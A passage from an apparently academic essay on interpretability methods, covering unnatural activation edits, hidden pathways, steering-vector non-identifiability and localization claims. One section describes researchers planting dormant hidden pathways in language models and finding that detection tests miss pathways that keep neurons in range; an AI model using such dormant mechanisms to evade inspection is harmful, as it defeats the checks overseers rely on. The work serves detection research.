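Some divergence from natural activations cannot affect the output. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and v is a vector for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, even if h + v is far from any natural activation. Divergence can also be harmless when later layers use only part of the information in the activation. If they respond only to whether a component is positive, then changing it from 2 to 9 makes no difference, even if 9 never naturally occurs alongside the other values.

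For the harmful kind, Grant and colleagues construct a small network that sums three units into a score and classifies an input as "A" if the score is above 0. Class A and class B each contain two kinds of input. The edit adds the average difference between A and B activations to a B activation.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
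| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit, a single vector added at exactly its natural size, changes the answer to "A" for both kinds of B. On the first kind it works through a hidden pathway, unit 3, which no unedited input activates. On the second kind it works through a normal route, unit 1, which also responds to real A inputs.

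When Grant and colleagues moved the edited activation to the nearest point between the two A activations, unit 3 became inactive and the answer was no longer "A". They take this to confirm that divergence caused the effect. The check is less decisive than it looks, because an average of natural activations may not behave like a natural activation. Here the nearest point is the midpoint of the two A activations, and that midpoint scores 0. Moving the second kind of B to its nearest point would also cancel its edit, even though that edit worked through a normal unit.

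A hidden pathway can also have effects that don't show up in the test at hand. In an extension of the example, a context signal too weak to change any of the unedited network's answers makes the edited network give a third answer, "C". Someone who tested the edit only without that signal would think it was safe.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. Unit 3 doesn't undermine the claim that adding the vector makes the network answer "A", but it does undermine the claim that the network recognises A inputs this way. Grant and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to identify harmful divergence in general. As a partial remedy, they trained alignments with an extra penalty when edited activations strayed from the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without making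 the edits less accurate. They warn that less divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### An earlier dispute about subspace patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" involving hidden pathways, using a network that copies its input. An input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the output depends only on the third.

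Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in the value from an input of 5, along the direction halfway between the first two hidden values. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network would give the same output if its input were 5, but the patch did not change the third hidden value, which normally carries the input to the output. Parasite features similarly combine a direction the model does not read with an unrelated direction that affects its output.

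Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. They used distributed alignment search to look for the order of the names in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the patch reversed the preference on average.

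| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches work. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depends on a component that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. There are many such components, because the matrix maps at least three quarters of its input dimensions to zero. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They expect to find similar directions in any feed-forward layer between two parts of the model that pass information to each other.

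Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that directions everyone accepts also fail the test in the table's second row. In the copying network, the third hidden value carries the signal. But if we remove the part of its direction that does not affect the output, the patch has only 20% of its original effect, raising the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. Natural activations vary along some directions that do not affect later layers, and there is no reason a faithful direction should exclude them.

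Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The feed-forward patch changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a task, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half is significant. Wu and colleagues also criticise the search for directions that change a single fact, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts, so the direction may simply return the answer from the other prompt. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

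Both sides agree that the copying network does little to settle the dispute. Rotating its hidden values makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal, so whether a direction counts as illusory depends on how we describe the network. Makelov and colleagues argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix the activations of different components. Wu and colleagues are right that failing the second-row test doesn't prove a direction is illusory, but the third row doesn't rely on that test. If the feed-forward layer normally passed on the order of the names, patching the whole layer should have done so too, unless two parts of the layer always cancel each other out.

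### Function vectors at their natural size

Naturalness is simpler to assess for steering vectors, because researchers can compare a vector's length with the size of the change that a prompt produces. Shih and colleagues did this for function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translating a word. They built each vector from prompts with ten worked examples of the task, by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads at the last token. For every correct prompt, they made a shuffled one that paired the examples with the wrong answers ("dog" with "gato", "cat" with "perro"). They took the difference between the model's activations on the two prompts as the natural change.

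They then tried to restore the task on shuffled prompts. The table gives the gain in the model's preference for the right answer, as a fraction of the gain from patching in the correct prompt's activation at the chosen layer and every later one. They made every edit at the last token of the prompt.

| Edit | Qwen, past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
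| Function vector, shortened to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Related directions, same full length | 0.612 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |
| Random direction, same full length | 0.175 | within the range above |

At full length, the vectors were 77 times the size of the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. At natural length, they had almost no effect. The activation that the model produces when it performs the task also had almost no effect when inserted at that layer alone. So the full-length vector doesn't recreate the model's usual state at that layer.

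In Llama, the function vector worked and the other directions of equal length did not. One of these was the natural change, stretched to the same length, so the function vector is not just an exaggerated version of what the prompt does. In Qwen, every related direction worked at least as well as the function vector, including one made for a different task. It is therefore hard to argue that Qwen's vector represents "put this in the past tense", even though it is good at producing past tenses.

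Shih and colleagues ran two further tests that count against other simple explanations. In the first, they added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtracting it soon after adding it removed the effect, so the vector had not quickly set up a task state that could continue without it. In the second, they changed which label stood for which answer. If the vector meant "give the correct answer", the effect of steering should have reversed with the labels. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse.

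These results cover one task and one layer in each model, and Shih and colleagues chose both because steering worked well there. They also edited only the last token. The layers were early, so the model may not yet have gathered information about the task at that position, or may hold it at several positions. The results therefore show that effective steering can be far from natural, but they don't show how often it is. The register edit worked with an ordinary difference between two average activations, so effective steering doesn't have to be far from natural.

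Size also matters because the bound on interaction effects grows with the length of the edit, so the effect of a vector 77 times the natural change may depend heavily on the rest of the model's state. But we can't tell good evidence from bad by length alone. In the network with three units, the edit was exactly the natural size and still activated a hidden pathway.

### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

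In a real model, nobody knows in advance which edits work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got round this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each pathway starts with a unit that computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

Here x is the input to a later layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is set slightly above the highest value of u·x across the test prompts. The unit is therefore inactive on all of them, and the model behaves as before. If an edit pushes u·x above b, the unit fires and can change the answer.

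The tasks were to choose "is" or "are" after a subject, and "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions, including activation patches, steering and distributed alignment search. Whenever an intervention produced the intended answer, they switched off the planted pathways. If the answer flipped back, the edit had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

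Liu and Chen first tested whether edits that succeed through the wrong mechanism leave the activation further from natural ones. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision, whereas the normal mechanism often needs a larger push. This may partly reflect how they built the pathways, which needed only a slight overshoot to fire. But it shows that an edit can stay close to natural activations and still work through the wrong mechanism.

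Their alternative looks at what happens after the edit:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the range of values each later neuron takes when the model gives a particular answer.
2. Apply the edit and note the answer.
3. Run the edited model again, but force every later neuron back into its usual range for that answer.
4. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears, as a fraction of its typical preference on ordinary prompts.

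A large loss means the answer depended on activity that doesn't normally accompany it. An edit that doesn't affect later layers scores 0, however far it moves the activation. Liu and Chen also tried a version that first moves each later layer's activity towards similar natural activity, to detect unusual combinations of values. The table gives the ranges across models and tasks.

| Method | Pathways that push neurons out of range | Pathways that keep every neuron in range |
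|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Forcing neurons into range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving towards natural combinations first | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The first column is the easier case, which Liu and Chen treat as a sanity check, since forcing neurons into range comes close to switching off the planted units directly. For the second column, they spread each pathway over 128 neurons and kept every neuron within its normal range, so that only the combination was unusual. No method worked reliably here, and both new methods did worse than guessing on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B. The disc has the same difficulty in two dimensions, because checking each coordinate separately would not reveal that (r, r) is outside it.

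### Searching for an edit makes the problem worse

Methods that optimise an edit for success do not inherently favour the model's own mechanism. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on the pronoun task with out-of-range pathways present, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. They then excluded the direction the search had found in the original model and the 32 directions along which activations vary most. The search still succeeded on 8–26% of examples, mostly through planted pathways. High accuracy on interchange interventions is therefore weak evidence about mechanism if the method was trained for the same kind of success.

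In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that depended on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the search's success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89% of examples. The penalty did not prevent wrong successes when the search was barred from the genuine directions. The search then succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its remaining successes were still wrong.

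Liu and Chen applied the range test to unmodified models to measure how common hidden pathways are, which tests on planted pathways cannot show. They counted a success as suspicious if forcing neurons into range removed an effect larger than a typical natural preference. Among ordinary patches, steering edits and unrestricted searches, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task.

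The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen barred the search from the direction it would normally use and from the one or four directions of greatest variation. About 30% of its successes on the "is" or "are" task were then suspicious. All of these edits were at the last token. They call these edits candidates because later layers can compensate when neurons are forced into range, and the true mechanism is unknown. The same restriction produced no suspicious cases among 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B, so a search that succeeds outside the main directions may simply have found more of the genuine signal.

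The low rates are reassuring only about hidden pathways that push neurons out of their range. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it. Unmodified models could therefore contain many pathways that keep neurons within their range and that the test would miss.

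### Edits that follow the natural geometry

Edits can also be designed from the start to stay among natural activations. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues did this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) for questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven answers lie roughly on a loop, in the order of the week. Ordinary steering from Monday to Thursday moves in a straight line across the loop. If the loop were a perfect circle of radius 1, the midpoint of that line would be only 0.22 from the centre, where no day's activation lies.

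Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the averages and moved the activation along the curve instead. The model's answer shifted from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight line, the answer tended to jump between days that are not adjacent, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day. They also measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without edits. Across days, months, letters and ages, the probabilities strayed 2.8 times as far on the line as on the curve.

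They then worked backwards from a series of natural outputs, searching for activations that would produce them without requiring the activations to be natural. The activations they found followed the fitted curve better than a straight line did (R² of 0.47–0.78, against 0.23–0.42). So in these tasks, edits that produce natural behaviour tend to be fairly natural themselves, though the match is far from perfect. The edits were also at layer 28 of 32, which leaves few layers in which activations and outputs could come to differ in how natural they are.

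Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that positions along such curves are the right variables for causal analysis, and that fitting the curves to natural activations would help rule out contrived alignments between networks and algorithms. This is promising for concepts with a known order, such as the days of the week. Tone, refusal and sycophancy have no obvious order, and the researchers have not yet tested such concepts. They also edited only the answer, not an intermediate value that the model goes on to use.

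For longer replies, an edit can match the target activations without matching the target behaviour, or the reverse. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two models whether the writer of a post was in the wrong. Some prompts added that the user thought so. They trained a small network to edit the activations at a middle layer so that the model would respond to one version of the prompt as if it had received the other. The network was trained to reproduce either the other prompt's activations or its next-word probabilities over a fixed reply.

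The edits trained on activations came closer to the natural state but had less of the intended effect. In an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they recovered 20.4% of the difference in next-word probabilities, compared with 47.8% for edits trained on behaviour. In a Gemma model, they could make the difference larger. The comparison isn't entirely even, because only the edits trained on behaviour could act on every token. Still, a small error in a direction that later layers use may matter more than a large error in one they ignore.

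The edits trained on behaviour might succeed through hidden pathways, the weakness that Liu and Chen exposed, so Im and colleagues used them only to generate hypotheses. The edits that mattered most were concentrated on the words of the question and on "filler" tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. To test whether the unedited model uses those tokens, Im and colleagues patched in its own activations from the other prompt. This recovered 16.2% of the difference in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek, between 2.3 and 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens. The recovery was only partial, but unlike the trained edits, it came from activations the model produced itself.

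### What would settle the question

If the claim is only that a variable makes a difference, the edited activation need not be one the model can reach unaided, because an unnatural value can show this as well as any other. If the claim is about unedited behaviour, requiring a natural activation is both too strict and too lenient. It would exclude harmless divergence and useful mismatches like the one in the register experiment, but it would allow edits that look ordinary where researchers make them and trigger something unusual later in the model's computation.

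Testing the route directly would be more informative. Suppose adding a vector for informality makes replies casual, and the effect passes through a few attention heads in later layers. A researcher could disable those heads while the model answers ordinary casual emails, with no vector added. If the replies become more formal, and general damage to the model can't account for it, the unedited model uses that route. If they stay casual, the heads may belong to a pathway that casual emails don't normally activate, or the model may have a backup. Checking whether the heads respond to casual emails at all would help distinguish these possibilities. The evidence that the model uses this route would be stronger if the vector also worked when scaled to the size of the change that casual emails produce.

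It is still unclear whether hidden pathways are a common problem, because the evidence so far covers only simple grammatical choices in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Progress depends on a test that can recognise unusual combinations of ordinary values, which current tests miss. If such a test reliably found planted hidden pathways but almost none in unmodified models, researchers could worry much less about unnatural edits. If it found many in unmodified models, they would have to re-examine much of the evidence that rests on successful patching.

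## Whether it matters that other edits work equally well

Suppose one research group finds a vector that makes a model's replies casual, and another finds a vector that works just as well but points in a different direction. Each group would like to say its vector explains the casual replies. The second finding might refute the first, add to it, or repeat it in a different form.

### Why many vectors have the same effect

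In a simple example, an activation has three coordinates. Raising the first by one unit raises a casualness score by 3, raising the second by one unit raises it by 4, and raising the third doesn't change it. A researcher who wants to raise the score by 5 can add (0.6, 0.8, 0), since 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Adding (0.6, 0.8, 7) works equally well.

Different changes to the first two coordinates can also have the same effect. Adding (1.67, 0, 0) raises the score by 5, and so does adding (0, 1.25, 0). Both coordinates affect the score, but more of one can make up for less of the other. Adding (4, −3, 0) changes both and leaves the score where it was, because the two effects cancel.

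Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this argument. Let J be the matrix that gives the rate at which each word's score changes with each coordinate of the activation. For a small dose α, adding αv changes the scores by roughly αJv. If some vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

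Adding v therefore has the same effect as adding v plus any multiple of v₀. Nobody can tell these vectors apart by looking at the model's outputs, which is why Venkatesh and Kurapath call steering vectors non-identifiable. They stress that steering still works, but they object to concluding that a vector represents a concept because adding it has the right effect.

The proof assumes that the outputs change smoothly, that the prompts are varied, that steering has some effect, and that edits are small enough for the linear approximation to hold. It also assumes that J maps at least one direction to zero. This is not guaranteed, because a vocabulary has far more words than an activation has coordinates, so every direction could affect some word. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so it must map v₀ to zero on all of them.

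As evidence that later layers ignore some directions, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied across 200 prompts. They found more than negligible variation along only about 60 directions in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096-dimensional activations, and at most 139 in Qwen2.5-3B, which has 2,048-dimensional ones. This is weak evidence. If they took one activation from each prompt, 200 prompts could not have revealed more than 199 directions. Later layers may also respond to a direction along which activations rarely vary, as they do in hidden pathways. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the ones later layers ignore.

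### Tests in Llama and Qwen

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea directly. They made steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, each from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, and applied them at the middle layer of both models. They then added a random vector of length one, at right angles to the steering vector, and used classifiers to score the replies with and without it. They reported the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible.

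With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. With 50 random vectors, the average was above 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In another test, which used different kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores, but greater variance would normally make d smaller, because the formula divides by the standard deviation.

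In another experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared each steering vector with the direction along which the activations varied most. The two often differed greatly, with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet d was never much above 0.25. They conclude that different methods can find different vectors with equivalent effects. But a direction of greatest variation has no preferred sign, since its reverse captures the same variation. If these directions changed the traits, some of the ten should have changed them the wrong way. Perhaps neither kind of vector changed the scores much at the strength they used.

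The raw word scores are more informative, because they show that perpendicular vectors also affected both models. Venkatesh and Kurapath added perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector, and these moved the scores 85–105% as much as steering had in Qwen and 54–84% as much in Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that the perpendicular addition moved the scores less than *replacing* the steering vector with a random one. The ratio was 0.67–0.73 in Qwen and 0.47–0.68 in Llama. But replacing a vector means removing one as well as adding another. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length differ by √2 times that length, so we would expect a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71, even if every direction affected the scores equally. Qwen's ratios are close to this.

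The experiments don't show that large additions have no noticeable effect, because the classifier tests used additions of length one, which may have been short compared with the steering vectors. The mathematical point still holds, because two vectors are indistinguishable in practice if they differ only along a direction that barely affects later layers. There is better evidence that much of a steering vector is unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues set between 85% and 96% of the coordinates of refusal vectors to zero and kept most of the effect. The coordinates to keep also overlapped more than chance would predict across vectors made by three different methods.

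### What the shortest edit settles

One response is to choose the shortest edit that works. In the example with three coordinates, (0.6, 0.8, 0) has length 1, and every other edit that raises the score by 5 is longer. The shortest edit has no parts that leave the score unchanged or cancel each other out, since these would add length without adding to the effect. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves a related result about the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it out. The two must nearly align if both lengths have to be close to 1, but they can be almost perpendicular if there is no limit on length.

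The shortest edit depends on the units. Suppose we record the first coordinate in units a tenth as large, as if switching from centimetres to millimetres. One new unit then raises the score by only 0.3. The shortest edit that raises the score by 5 is now about (0.093, 1.243, 0), which is (0.009, 1.243, 0) in the old units. The first coordinate's share of the effect has dropped from 36% to less than 1%, although the model is the same.

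Networks have no built-in units for determining which edit is smallest. Venkatesh and Kurapath show that one can multiply a layer's activations by any invertible matrix A, and the weights applied to them by the inverse of A, without changing anything the network computes afterwards. The steering vector v becomes Av, which may have a different length and direction. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same freedom at the end of a language model, where such a change does not alter the probability of any next word.

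One defence of ordinary length is that we want to explain the model as its developers trained it, not a rescaled version. Transformers also normalise each activation by something close to its ordinary length before passing it to a layer, so this length does play a part in the computation. But the normalisation uses the length of the whole activation, not the length of the edit, so it gives no reason to think that the shorter of two edits with the same effect is closer to the usual cause.

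Researchers have proposed other measures. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the causal inner product, which adjusts for how coordinates vary together so that concepts that can vary independently are roughly perpendicular. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) argues for an "atomic" inner product instead. It reports that the angles between the activations of 128 randomly chosen Wikidata entities centred near 90° under the atomic measure but consistently differed from 90° under the ordinary one, apparently because the activations shared one dominant direction.

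Angles near 90° are limited evidence, though. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that similar findings for the causal inner product became less impressive when other researchers pointed out that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. A measure could therefore produce such angles without tracking which concepts are causally independent.

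Adjusting for covariance can even reintroduce components that have no effect on the score. Suppose all three coordinates have a variance of 1, and the first and third have a correlation of 0.5 on ordinary prompts. If we measure length relative to this covariance, the shortest edit that raises the score by 5 is (0.6, 0.8, 0.3). The third coordinate still doesn't affect the score, but moving it along with the first makes the edit more typical of ordinary activations. That may be a good reason to prefer the edit, but it is a different goal from changing only the components that affect the score.

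Anyone who claims that the smallest edit identifies the cause therefore has to defend a measure of size. One can avoid this problem by reporting how the score depends on each coordinate instead of reporting an edit: the score rises by 3 for each unit of the first coordinate, by 4 for each unit of the second, and not at all for the third. Changing the units changes these numbers but not the dependence they describe. On Woodward's account, an explanation is a pattern of dependence, and a single edit is only one piece of evidence about that pattern.

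### Edits that work in the wrong place

Rival edits can also differ in where they act. Researchers often propose that some part of a model holds a piece of information, edit that part, and treat success as confirmation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to question this inference. They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly, such as where Paris is. To locate each fact, they added noise to its subject (here, "Paris"), restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. They then edited the weights of a single layer to make the model give a false answer.

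Knowing where a fact was located barely helped predict where an edit would succeed. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location results for each fact raised this to 94.8%. One reason may be that there was little variation to predict, since average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and other measures of success. They suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They see where a model carries information and where best to change its answer as separate questions.

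Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about edits to the outputs of attention heads rather than to weights. They used probes to find the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. They first steered these heads with average differences between activations. This made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative, and it worked far better than steering 16 random sets of the same size. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the chosen heads matter for truthfulness.

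But a weak result at random heads might only mean that the edit was poor. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edits, searching for the best possible change at a given set of heads. Edits at the chosen heads then worked about as well as training the model for truthfulness with no restriction on heads, but edits at random heads often worked equally well. When Wang and Veitch edited one head at a time, 5 of the 24 they sampled matched the unrestricted training, and probes could not read any of those five accurately.

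Wang and Veitch distinguish a weak and a strong sense of "location". In the weak sense, a behaviour is located wherever an edit can change it, so a successful edit proves the claim by definition. In the strong sense, the location has to be unique, or at least necessary for the behaviour. They can think of no useful sense in which a behaviour is located somewhere if editing there works no better than editing a random location.

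This seems right as a criticism of using edits as evidence, but it does not show that truthfulness has no location in the unedited model. Trained edits can exploit routes that the model doesn't normally use, as Liu and Chen found when they planted hidden pathways. Success at a random head may therefore be due more to the training than to the head. The experiment also covers only one behaviour in one fairly old model.

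The heads may not be independent alternatives either. They all write to the same residual stream, so edits at two different heads could send much the same signal to the same later components. The edits would then affect the model's behaviour through the same route, despite starting at different heads.

### Which rivals conflict

Most causal claims can be true together. A car's footbrake and handbrake can both stop it, and two vectors can both control a model's tone. The components along both vectors can also be difference-makers. Finding another edit that works equally well counts only against a claim of uniqueness, such as that a vector is *the* direction for informality or that a head is *the* place where the model handles truth.

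Explanations can also coexist because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts two explanations as incompatible only if they answer the same question and simplify in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, and found 85 subnetworks that performed the task perfectly, with an average of 536 ways to interpret the neurons of each as logic gates. That makes more than 45,000 explanations that are incompatible by this standard, and preferring the subnetworks with the fewest parts still left more than one.

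Many of these may not be true rivals. The researchers ran each subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, which shows that it *can* do the task alone, not that the full network relies on it. Another result is harder to dismiss. When they tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions on the full network, both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network but fell as the network learned more tasks, up to four. A language model is much larger and does far more, so it is hard to say what to expect there.

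Whether it matters that other steering vectors work equally well depends on how the vectors differ. Those that differ only in a component that doesn't affect the score give the same explanation. Adding (0.6, 0.8, 7) raises the score because it raises the first two coordinates, exactly as adding (0.6, 0.8, 0) does. The 7 is an irrelevant detail, like the shape of Sophie's target.

Rivals that differ by a cancelling component can give different explanations, although Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof treats them like other rivals. Suppose the first coordinate tracks how casual the user's email is, and the second tracks whether it is about a party. Adding (1.67, 0, 0) has the same effect on the score as adding (0, 1.25, 0). But "the reply was casual because the email was casual" and "the reply was casual because the email was about a party" are different explanations. Both coordinates affect tone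 in general, but which one explains a particular reply depends on which one the email raised.

Equally effective edits that work through different mechanisms give different explanations. One vector might change how the model reads the email, while another only makes slang more likely. Both could produce equally casual replies on every prompt in a test set, even if only one of them, or neither, is related to why unedited replies are casual.

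The angle between two edit vectors is a poor guide to whether they affect the output through the same mechanism. The edits (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) are perpendicular, but if the output depends only on the first coordinate, they work in the same way. Perpendicular directions can also interact in later layers, so Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter test of independence, which checks whether removing one direction changes how strongly the other appears in the model's activations.

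Cheng and colleagues found that different refusal vectors act through largely interchangeable connections, which is more direct evidence about routes. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of connections they acted through generally overlapped by about 90% or more. Random sets twice as large preserved less than 10% of a vector's effect. For this behaviour, at the one layer the researchers tested in each model, the different vectors look more like versions of one explanation than competing explanations.

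### How to tell the cases apart

Suppose two vectors, v and w, make replies equally casual. Adding v − w on its own tests whether the model uses the difference between them. If they differ only in a component that later layers don't use, those layers' outputs to the residual stream will stay the same. If the outputs change but the tone doesn't, the vectors differ in something the model uses.

A second test is to steer with w while holding the later components that v acts through at their unedited values.

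| How v and w differ | Adding v − w | Steering with w while v's route is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Only in an idle component | Later layers compute the same as before | Fails |
| Different starting points, shared route | Later layers change only until the routes join | Fails if the block comes after the routes join |
| Separate routes | Activity changes along both routes, even if the tone does not | Still works |

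Both tests need a range of prompts, because a component can be idle on one prompt and active on another. The doses should also be modest, or the difference between two harmless vectors might activate a hidden pathway. The second test can mislead if blocking a route activates a backup, because w would then seem to have its own route.

If the routes are separate, a researcher has to find out which of them ordinary prompts use. Applying the three checks for mediation to v and w separately can show this. If v carries most of the prompt's effect on tone and w almost none, v belongs in the explanation and w is only another way to change the tone. If each carries about half, both groups of researchers have found part of the cause, and each was wrong only if it claimed to have found all of it.

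## Whether the effect must hold under other conditions

A steering vector can make one reply more casual and the next more formal, even when there is no competing vector. Woodward calls a causal relation stable to the extent that it continues to hold when background conditions change. The dispute is over how stable an intervention's effect must be for the intervention to explain the model's behaviour.

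### Stability comes in degrees

For Woodward, a background circumstance is any circumstance that the values of the cause and the effect do not specify. In the claim that pressing a car's accelerator pedal makes the car speed up, for example, the pedal's connection to the engine is a background circumstance. In a steering experiment, the cause is the activation's component along the vector and the effect is the tone of the reply, so the background includes the prompt and the rest of the activation. It does not include the dose, because the dose sets the cause.

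Almost every causal relation fails under some conditions, so stability is a matter of degree. A relation is more stable if it holds under more conditions, especially those we consider important. Two relations are easy to compare when one holds under all the conditions where the other does, and under others too. If one vector works on emails but not on stories, and another does the reverse, there may be no answer to which is more stable.

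An effect can be strong on average without being stable across conditions. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2017), in *Stability, breadth and guidance*, point out that two causes can be equally strong on average even if one works in every part of a population and the other works strongly in some parts and not at all in others. They cite evidence that people prefer explanations based on the cause that works in every part.

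### Breadth and guidance

Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo argue that philosophers have used "stability" for two different virtues. The first is breadth. One claim is broader than another if it holds under all the background conditions where the other holds, and under some where the other doesn't. Suppose a gene makes people take risks, such as going bungee jumping. "The gene causes bungee jumping" holds only where people can afford to jump and have somewhere to do it. "The gene causes risk-taking" is broader because it holds there and in many other places.

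The second virtue is guidance. A claim provides more guidance the more fully it specifies the conditions the relation depends on. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" and "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" apply to exactly the same patients, because high-density cholesterol is largely harmless. The second claim is no broader, but a doctor who knows it can tell which patients are not at risk.

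Blanchard and colleagues separate broad claims from guiding claims because they serve different ideals. A broad claim shows that the outcome would have occurred even if the circumstances had been somewhat different, while a guiding claim shows which circumstances it depended on. These ideals can conflict. Suppose a treatment usually cures patients with variant A of a gene, but cures some patients with variant B and makes others worse, for reasons too complex to describe. "The treatment causes recovery" covers the variant B patients who benefit. "The treatment causes recovery in patients with variant A" leaves them out, but a doctor who relies on it will harm fewer people. Which claim is better depends on whether the doctor cares more about curing as many patients as possible or about avoiding harm.

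### A single reply and a general tendency

An explanation of a single event can meet the interventionist minimum without either virtue, because the causal relation only has to hold in the actual circumstances. The informal direction can therefore explain one casual reply even if removing it has no effect on any other prompt. Guidance would still improve the explanation by identifying which features of this prompt allowed the direction to affect the reply.

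A claim about a general behaviour, such as that a certain direction makes the model write casually, needs breadth, as Joshi and colleagues require. The effect must hold across the prompts the claim is supposed to cover. A researcher whose vector lacks breadth can instead give guidance by stating a narrower range where the claim holds, such as emails in English. A claim that states no range and fails on many ordinary prompts is false as a generalisation, even if it accurately describes the cases that worked.

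### How often steering goes the wrong way

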